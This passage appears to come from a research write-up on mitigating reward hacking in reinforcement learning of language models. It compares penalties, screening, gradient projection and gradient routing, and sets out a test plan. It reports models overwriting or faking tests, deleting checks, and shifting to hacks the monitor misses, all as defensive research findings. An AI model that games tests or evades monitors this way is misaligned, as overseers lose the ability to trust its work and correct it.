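An engineer who can accept up to 7% tampering wants model B. With both terms measured in percentage points, B beats A only if the penalty weight is below 1.67, and beats C only if the weight is above 5. No weight meets both conditions, so minimising a weighted sum can never select B. Xin and colleagues note that when losses are convex, each Pareto optimal point can be reached with some set of weights, but this guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks. A projection rule that starts near B, or a method with an explicit limit on tampering, could stop at B. We don't know whether real reward-hacking problems have trade-offs of this shape.

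Lastly, a penalty can let tampering rise during training before it falls, as the example with the hump in M showed. One-sided projection prevents this rise if the gradients are exact and the steps are small. That matters if the agent has access to real systems while it trains. Otherwise, it is reasonable to do a few extra runs to find a good penalty.

### Penalties tested against reward hacking

A benchmark from December 2025 shows how well ordinary penalties can work. It uses the LeetCode environment described earlier, in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the function that tests its code. With no intervention, the trained model hacked on about 79% of evaluation problems, compared with almost none for a model trained without the loophole.

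The benchmark compared three interventions, with three seeds for each setting:

- A penalty subtracted 3 points, the full reward for a correct program, from each flagged response.
- Screening dropped flagged responses from the update.
- Inoculation prompting added a system prompt that encouraged hacking during training, then removed it for testing.

With perfect labels, the penalty kept hacking at about zero, while screening let it rise to 0.9%. Both models solved more problems than the model trained without the loophole, which the experimenters had not expected and could not explain. This shows that suppressing the hack need not reduce coding performance, at least when the labels are perfect.

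Results were less consistent with imperfect monitors. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, was about 80% accurate during training, yet using it as a penalty still kept hacking at 0% in all three runs. Randomly flipping 10% of the perfect labels produced a monitor more accurate than the probe, but the model learned to hack in one of the three penalty runs, giving an average hacking rate of 15%. Random errors may be worse than the probe's errors, or three runs may be too few to tell.

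The penalty in the failed run was slightly too small. A hack earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if the monitor missed it. With 90% caught, hacks earned 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for an unflagged wrong program, so training still favoured hacking over failing. The experimenters calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1, which agrees with the threshold of 3.75 above.

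Penalties based on the language-model judge prevented hacking despite its many false alarms, but the model learned less coding. With screening based on the same judge, the model ended up hacking in two of the three runs. Screening can fail suddenly when the monitor flags most of a batch, because the few hacks it misses then dominate the update.

Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run, out of about 15 runs of each kind. Chance could easily produce that difference. At equal monitor accuracy, however, screened models solved more problems, by about 2.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). Inoculation prompting gave only partial protection, which varied widely between runs, and the most protective prompt also reduced coding performance the most.

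*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 conference paper, reports similar findings in two environments, a coding task with tests the model can overwrite and a medical conversation in which the reward partly favours flattery. The best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. Imperfect monitors and differences between runs remained problems.

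Neither comparison includes projection, and the SafeGrad and trusted-direction experiments did not include a tuned penalty as a baseline. No published experiment appears to compare one-sided projection with a range of penalty weights on a task where misbehaviour earns reward. Until someone runs one, the penalty is the better default because it is simpler, it has worked directly against reward hacking, and gradient surgery has performed poorly against tuned weights in other settings. Penalties can push cheating into forms that the monitor does not detect, but projection against the same monitor could do the same.

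### A fair comparison

The missing experiment would need little compute. A run in the LeetCode environment took about three hours on four data-centre GPUs, so testing five penalty weights with three seeds each would take about 45 hours on the same hardware.

Every method should start from the same model and use the same monitor, prompts and number of generated responses. The comparison needs these groups of runs:

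1. Ordinary training with the loophole, and ordinary training without it.
2. Penalties at roughly doubling weights, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so that the range extends well past 3/(s − f).
3. One-sided projection without a restoring term, and with several values of ρ.
4. Projection against a random direction, to show whether the direction matters.

Each method needs its own learning-rate search. Projection changes the step length, so a rate that suits the penalty may be wrong for projection. Neighbouring rates in the search grid should differ by a factor of two or three rather than ten.

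A comparison at equal compute has to count this tuning. If projection adds 20% to the compute for each run, the compute for 18 penalty runs is enough for 15 projection runs. A method judged by its best result across 50 settings will usually look better than an equally good one judged by its best across five. The engineer should choose settings on one set of problems and report results on another.

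Three seeds are enough to discard bad settings but too few to show that a setting is safe. Hacking tends either to take over a run or to stay near zero. If it takes over in a third of runs, three runs in a row will still be clean 30% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 20% with 95% confidence takes 14 clean runs in a row. These should use new seeds, since the earlier ones helped to select the setting.

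The results should appear as complete trade-off curves, with a point for every run, including failed ones. One axis is the share of problems the model solves honestly when the loophole is closed. The other is the true rate of tampering when it is open, measured with the full hidden tests instead of the monitor used in training. A single combined score would hide the trade-off, and the ranking of methods can depend on its weights. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, MGDA ranked above PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score and below it when the languages counted equally.

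Tampering during training belongs in a separate plot, because two methods can reach the same final result after very different amounts of it. Projection would be worth its extra complexity if it solved more problems than every penalty at the same tampering rate, or if it did equally well with much less tuning or with less tampering during training.

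## Testing for side effects the projection cannot detect

A perfect projection guarantees only that each update leaves M, the rate of flagged misbehaviour on the training prompts, unchanged to first order. The logged values of g·m can therefore look fine while the model changes in ways that would worry the engineer. The mechanism predicts four such side effects. No published experiment appears to test any of them for gradient projection in reinforcement learning, so the evidence comes from related methods.

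| Predicted side effect | Evidence from related methods | Status for projection in RL |
|---|---|---|
| The model earns the same reward through misbehaviour that the direction does not cover | Shown for reward penalties | Suggested |
| The model loses useful skills that share the blocked direction | Suggested by RL with steering vectors | Untested |
| The measured direction stops tracking the behaviour | Shown in supervised fine-tuning, mixed in RL | Suggested |
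| The model misbehaves on prompts unlike those in training | Shown for other safeguards in supervised fine-tuning | Untested |

### Other routes to the same reward

Projection changes the update but not the reward, so tampering that the monitor misses still receives the full reward. Adding a fourth response to the toy coding task, tampering that the monitor never flags, shows the effect. Correct programs, flagged tampering and unflagged tampering each start at 10% of answers, and wrong programs make up the other 70%.

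Correct programs and unflagged tampering have the same R and the same M, so the update cannot separate them, and their shares stay equal throughout training. By the time only 3% of answers are wrong, each has reached about 45%. Without projection, unflagged tampering would have reached about 32%, because flagged tampering would have taken an equal share. Projection lowers total tampering from about 65% to 52%, but it makes unflagged tampering more common than with no safeguard.

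A real network could do better than this, because two kinds of tampering may depend on the same parameters, in which case projecting out m slows both. The monitor cannot measure how much the two overlap, so that has to be tested separately.

Wu and Tang ran the closest existing test. While their models wrote training answers, they removed any positive component along the "shortcut" direction from the activations in several layers. After training, the two models still cheated on 72% and 53% of problems, compared with 99.9% and 79% without a safeguard. They attribute this to the parameters being free to "route around" the blocked direction. The original route may also have survived, since the block applied only while the models generated answers and not to the updates. When they used the same direction to reduce the reward of suspicious answers, cheating fell to 25% and 15%, which shows that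 the direction contained useful information and that the result depended heavily on how they used it.

### Gradient routing and the unchanged reward

The best evidence that misbehaviour can move from one form to another comes from the number-puzzle experiment by Ward and colleagues. Before reinforcement learning, they gave Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, supervised training that left it hacking on 4.7% of attempts, which made it more likely to discover the hacks during reinforcement learning. The experiment's monitor detected only fake tests.

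With no safeguard, the model learned to fake the test on most attempts. A reward penalty eliminated fake tests, but the model then deleted the number check on about 26% of attempts, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Someone who knew only about fake tests could easily have approved this model. To illustrate this risk, Ward and colleagues chose the best baseline run using only the proxy reward and the monitor's flags, and that run hacked on 28% of attempts.

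Their own method, GRAFT, uses the same monitor but leaves the reward alone:

1. Add two small adapters to every layer of the frozen model, one for keeping and the other for deleting.
2. Generate answers with both adapters switched on, and score them with the original reward.
3. If the monitor flags an answer, use it to update only the deletable adapter, at double strength. Otherwise, use it to update both.
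4. At the same time, train the other adapter by itself on LeetCode problems that have no loophole.
5. After training, remove the deletable adapter.

Before the removal, the model faked tests on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, its total hack rate was 1.6%, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the base model when no loophole was available. (Figures in the paper's appendix imply a gain of 19 points.) These are averages over eight training runs.

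The control without routing updated both adapters on every answer and then removed the same one. It solved about as many puzzles but still hacked on roughly 22% of attempts, so removing half of the new parameters does not explain the result. Training on the LeetCode problems alone did not teach hacking, but it improved puzzle-solving only slightly.

Leaving the reward unchanged would help against hacks that the monitor never flags, because the net push towards an answer depends on how far its reward is above the average. Suppose that any successful hack earns 1. If a penalty has eliminated fake tests and the model solves a quarter of the puzzles honestly, the average reward is about 0.25, and an unflagged hack earns 0.75 more than that. With GRAFT, fake tests still earn 1. Once 80% of attempts earn full reward, mostly through fake tests, an unflagged hack earns only 0.2 more than the average,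 so training pushes the model much less towards a second way of cheating.

Ward and colleagues suggest two other mechanisms. If the deletable adapter already makes unflagged hacks likely, those hacks produce smaller updates when they occur. The updates may also strengthen hacking features that already exist in that adapter instead of creating new ones in the adapter that stays. The evidence for both is limited, but reduced exploration cannot be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also helped in supervised training, where the examples are fixed.

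In that experiment, Qwen3-32B learned from recordings of coding agents. About half of the recordings contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the finished model trained with routing cheated on none of 99 tasks. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%, and the version without routing cheated on about 80%. Each result comes from one training run. With ordinary prompts, most methods had low hack rates, and routing showed no clear advantage.

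Like GRAFT, projection leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to edit updates. But it affects incentives more like a penalty does, because both subtract a multiple of m from g. This makes flagged hacks count for less but leaves unflagged hacks at full value. Flagged hacks also stay too rare to raise the average reward, whereas under GRAFT they become common enough to do so. Projection therefore seems likely to push training towards unflagged hacks, much as the penalty did. It also has no separate set of parameters to delete if a hack gets through.

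This evidence is indirect, because Ward and colleagues did not test projection. They also deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail, so the 26% figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. In the LeetCode benchmark described earlier, penalties based on quite inaccurate monitors often worked well.

GRAFT can also fail. In a toy arithmetic task, swapping which hacks the monitor flagged left a small model hacking about 60% of the time after the deletion. If the model starts to hack on every attempt, it has no honest answers left to learn from. The method also requires letting the model misbehave throughout training, which is acceptable only in a well-sealed environment.

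### Useful skills that share the blocked direction

Let S be some useful skill, such as repairing broken tests when a user asks for it, and let s be the direction that improves it fastest. A projected step changes S at the rate

g'·s = g·s − (g·m)(m·s) / |m|².

If m·s is positive, projection during a conflict makes the model learn the skill more slowly, or even get worse at it. A restoring term subtracts a further ρ(m·s), so it can erode what the model already knew even if the task gradient has no effect on the skill. Some overlap is likely because repairing a test and tampering with one involve similar edits to similar files. The loss will not show up in the task reward if none of the training problems ask for repairs.

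An internal direction for unwanted behaviour can overlap with one for wanted behaviour. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.5-27B on coding tasks with deliberately faulty tests. They computed one direction by comparing passages where the model decided to hack with the rest of its reasoning, and another by doing the same for passages where it explicitly declined. The cosine between the two directions was 0.35, so removing the hacking direction would also remove part of the direction for declining. The overlap may arise because both kinds of passage tend to occur at a decision point, shortly before the model acts.

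Meek and colleagues avoided this by subtracting one direction from the other, which cancels the part they share. An engineer can try the same thing when estimating m, by contrasting flagged answers with answers where the model identified the loophole but did not exploit it. Meek and colleagues applied their directions only to a finished model, where the directions reduced hacking without a significant loss of capability.

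In preventive steering, the engineer adds the unwanted direction to the model's activations during training and stops adding it afterward. Because the direction is already present, training is less likely to build it into the weights. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested this against emergent misalignment in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. With supervised training, steering along an "evil" direction reduced emergent misalignment by about 97% on average, and the model still learned harmless tasks.

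In reinforcement learning, however, the same technique stopped the model from learning. Ordinary GRPO training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems from 66% to 91%. With preventive steering, accuracy was 66% at the weaker strength and 38% at the stronger one. Mixing in batches of safe supervised examples instead of steering did not reduce accuracy.

The steered model wrote the answers used for training, but the test used the model without steering, so what the model had learned probably no longer fitted. This mismatch is a more likely explanation for the result than maths sharing a direction with evil. Projection does not alter activations, so it would not cause the mismatch. The result is still a warning that a safeguard can work in supervised training and fail in reinforcement learning.

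Ward and colleagues also tried preventive steering on the number puzzles. It reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems not used in training, the steered model solved 36%, while the base model solved 61%. The steered model also replaced the tests with ones that always pass on 14% of attempts, up from 0.5%. Some of this damage came from learning to hack, since a model trained with no safeguard solved only 45%.

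Wu and Tang found some evidence against a large loss of skill. They also blocked the shortcut direction in a version of their task without the loophole. Scores on three coding benchmarks rose or fell by at most 3 percentage points, which they attribute to sampling variation.

### When the direction stops tracking the behaviour

Training can make a direction inaccurate by changing the model's internal representations. Most measurements of this effect track the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that it drifted throughout instruction fine-tuning in several models, with the largest shift early on. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), fine-tuning on harmful examples turned a similar direction by 54 degrees on average, and a defence reduced this to 20 degrees. If a misbehaviour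 gradient turned by the same angles, projecting against the old estimate would leave 66% of the harmful component in the update at 54 degrees and 12% at 20 degrees.

Re-estimating the direction corrects for rotation but will not help if the behaviour no longer depends on that direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on a series of ordinary tasks while mixing in 500 safety examples. On Mistral-7B, teaching the model to copy safe answers reduced its compliance with harmful requests by 51 percentage points compared with the base model. Teaching it to match the base model's predictions reduced compliance by only 5 points, even though it better preserved the original refusal direction.

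On Llama-3-8B, refusals mostly continued even after Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed the refusal direction they had just measured in the trained model. They conclude that preserving the original direction is not a reliable sign of safe behaviour. Here the models became safer while the direction changed, but misbehaviour could also grow without a matching change in the direction.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction hardly changed, even in models that had learned to cheat. But none of the models compared had trained with a safeguard based on the direction, so the result does not show whether the direction would stay accurate during such training.

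A student's final project for a Stanford course tested adding such a measure to the reward. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions in which the user first stated a belief in a wrong answer. The reward subtracted a judge model's score for how much the response deferred to the user. In two training runs, the judge's score fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points out of 100, but the model's activations moved further along a "sycophancy" direction.

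The increase was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The original model gave nearly the same reading when it processed the same answers, so almost all of the increase came from the text. The trained model had not learned to conceal sycophancy in its weights. The judge and the internal measure were responding to different features of the writing.

The student then penalised the internal measure as well. The measure fell by 1.2 standard deviations, while the judge's score did not differ significantly from the base model's. About a quarter of that fall came from changes in how the model processed text, rather than from the text itself. These results are only suggestive, because the project covered one model and one trait and ran the combined penalty only once. Projection does not reward a low score on the measure, so it may put less pressure on the model to lower the measure in this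 way, but it does not block updates that earn reward without moving along the measured direction.

### Misbehaviour outside the training prompts

M is an average over the training prompts, so it can stay constant while misbehaviour rises on some prompts and falls on others. Suppose half of the prompts have the misbehaviour gradient (1, 1) and the other half have (1, −1). The average is m = (1, 0), so projection leaves an update of (0, 1) unchanged. That update raises misbehaviour on the first half and lowers it by the same amount on the second. If users mostly send prompts of the first kind, the deployed model will misbehave more even though M has not changed. Misbehaviour would also rise by the same amount on a new kind of prompt with the gradient (0, 1).

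Blocking a direction can still help far beyond the training data. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a supervised method related to projection, removes chosen concepts from a model's activations during training. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, with a good balance between safety and task performance. CAFT requires a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. People must then decide which features to remove for each model.

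A model that does well on standard questions can still misbehave on others, though. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When they used a system prompt to request answers as Python strings, which resembled the code examples, 22% were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained the model on poisonous fish recipes mixed with harmless recipes for other dishes. It misbehaved on some questions about fishing or the sea but not on ordinary versions of the same questions.

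Further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat examples did not remove the effect of the insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found less conditional misalignment when the training examples came from the model itself, as they do in reinforcement learning, but it did not disappear. They did not test projection, which might avoid the problem if m captured the general tendency to misbehave, or reproduce it if m mostly captured the behaviour in one setting. Checking the gradients would not offer much reassurance either, since Mueller and colleagues found almost no relationship between gradient conflict during training and accuracy on new data.

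### A test plan

These tests can use the same runs as the comparison with penalties, with the base model added. The runs should be long enough to detect a delay in discovering the loophole. In the LeetCode benchmark, *Steering RL Training*, the model discovered it after about 80–100 steps. With a fourfold delay, roughly what Deng and colleagues saw with some of their trusted directions, the model would not discover it until 320–400 steps, well past the benchmark's usual 200.

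The engineer should keep at least one measure of misbehaviour out of training and not use it to choose the direction, settings or checkpoint. For coding, this can be the full hidden tests. People should also read a random sample of unflagged answers. If 26% of answers contain an unflagged hack, as in Ward and colleagues' penalty runs, a sample of ten will include at least one about 95% of the time. If readers find no hacks in 300 answers, the rate is at most about 1% with 95% confidence, provided they can recognise a hack.

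Evaluations need to count attempts to cheat separately from successful cheating. On 14% of test problems, the unprotected LeetCode model gave a correct solution but also overwrote the test function. Those solutions pass the hidden tests, so a score based only on those tests would miss the overwriting.

The share of problems the model solves when it has no loophole to exploit measures how much it has really learned, as in the comparison with penalties.

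**Unseen forms of the hack.** An engineer who knows of three hacks should leave one or two out of the estimate of m and use them for testing. The evaluation should also change superficial details. *Steering RL Training* used ten different names for the test function, because a model might have learned only to overwrite the one named in training. The benchmark also includes variants in which the prompt shows some of the tests and the model can edit them. The base model already hacks those variants sometimes, so the evaluation should measure the increase over the base model's rate.

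Ward and colleagues show why this test should include a different task. They gave LeetCode problems with visible, editable tests to models trained on number puzzles. The penalised models wrote the expected answers directly into their code on 29% of attempts, compared with 9% for the base model and 8% for GRAFT. GRAFT had an advantage because its training included LeetCode problems without a loophole, but the version without routing had the same advantage and did so on 19% of attempts.

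Some prompts should also imitate the format and subject of the training data while asking about something else. Comparing them with matched versions that lack those cues would show whether the cues trigger misbehaviour.

General benchmarks in maths, writing and factual knowledge can detect broad damage, but tasks close to the blocked behaviour are more likely to reveal a narrow loss of skill. For a model trained not to tamper with tests, these tasks include writing new tests, repairing faulty ones and replacing a test function when the user requests it.

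The same applies to refusals. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral-7B to copy safe answers, its refusal rate on harmless requests that looked risky rose by 53 percentage points on one benchmark, but its scores on the training tasks hardly changed.

The engineer copies the final model and briefly continues reinforcement learning with the loophole open and no projection or other safeguard, counting the steps until tampering reaches, say, 10%. The engineer then does the same with a model trained without the loophole. If that model takes 80 steps and the projected model takes only 10, the projected model had probably learned much of the hack already. Both models need to start with similar rates of tampering, because a hack that is already more common will usually spread faster.

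Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that emergent misalignment held back by a KL penalty returns after very little training without the penalty. A fast return matters most if someone else will fine-tune the model later. If nobody will train it again, the engineer can give this test less weight than the direct measures of behaviour.

The clearest evidence against projection would be a fall in flagged tampering without a fall in total tampering, as judged by the measure kept out of training. Even if total tampering fell, the result would count against projection if a penalty achieved the same reduction with more honest solutions or less damage to other skills. A repeated rise in held-out hacks above their level in unprotected training would also count against it, because projection would then be making the hardest cases more common. If held-out hacks fell along with flagged ones over several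 long runs, and blocking a random direction had no such effect, that would be good evidence that the blocked direction captures something broader than what the monitor flags.
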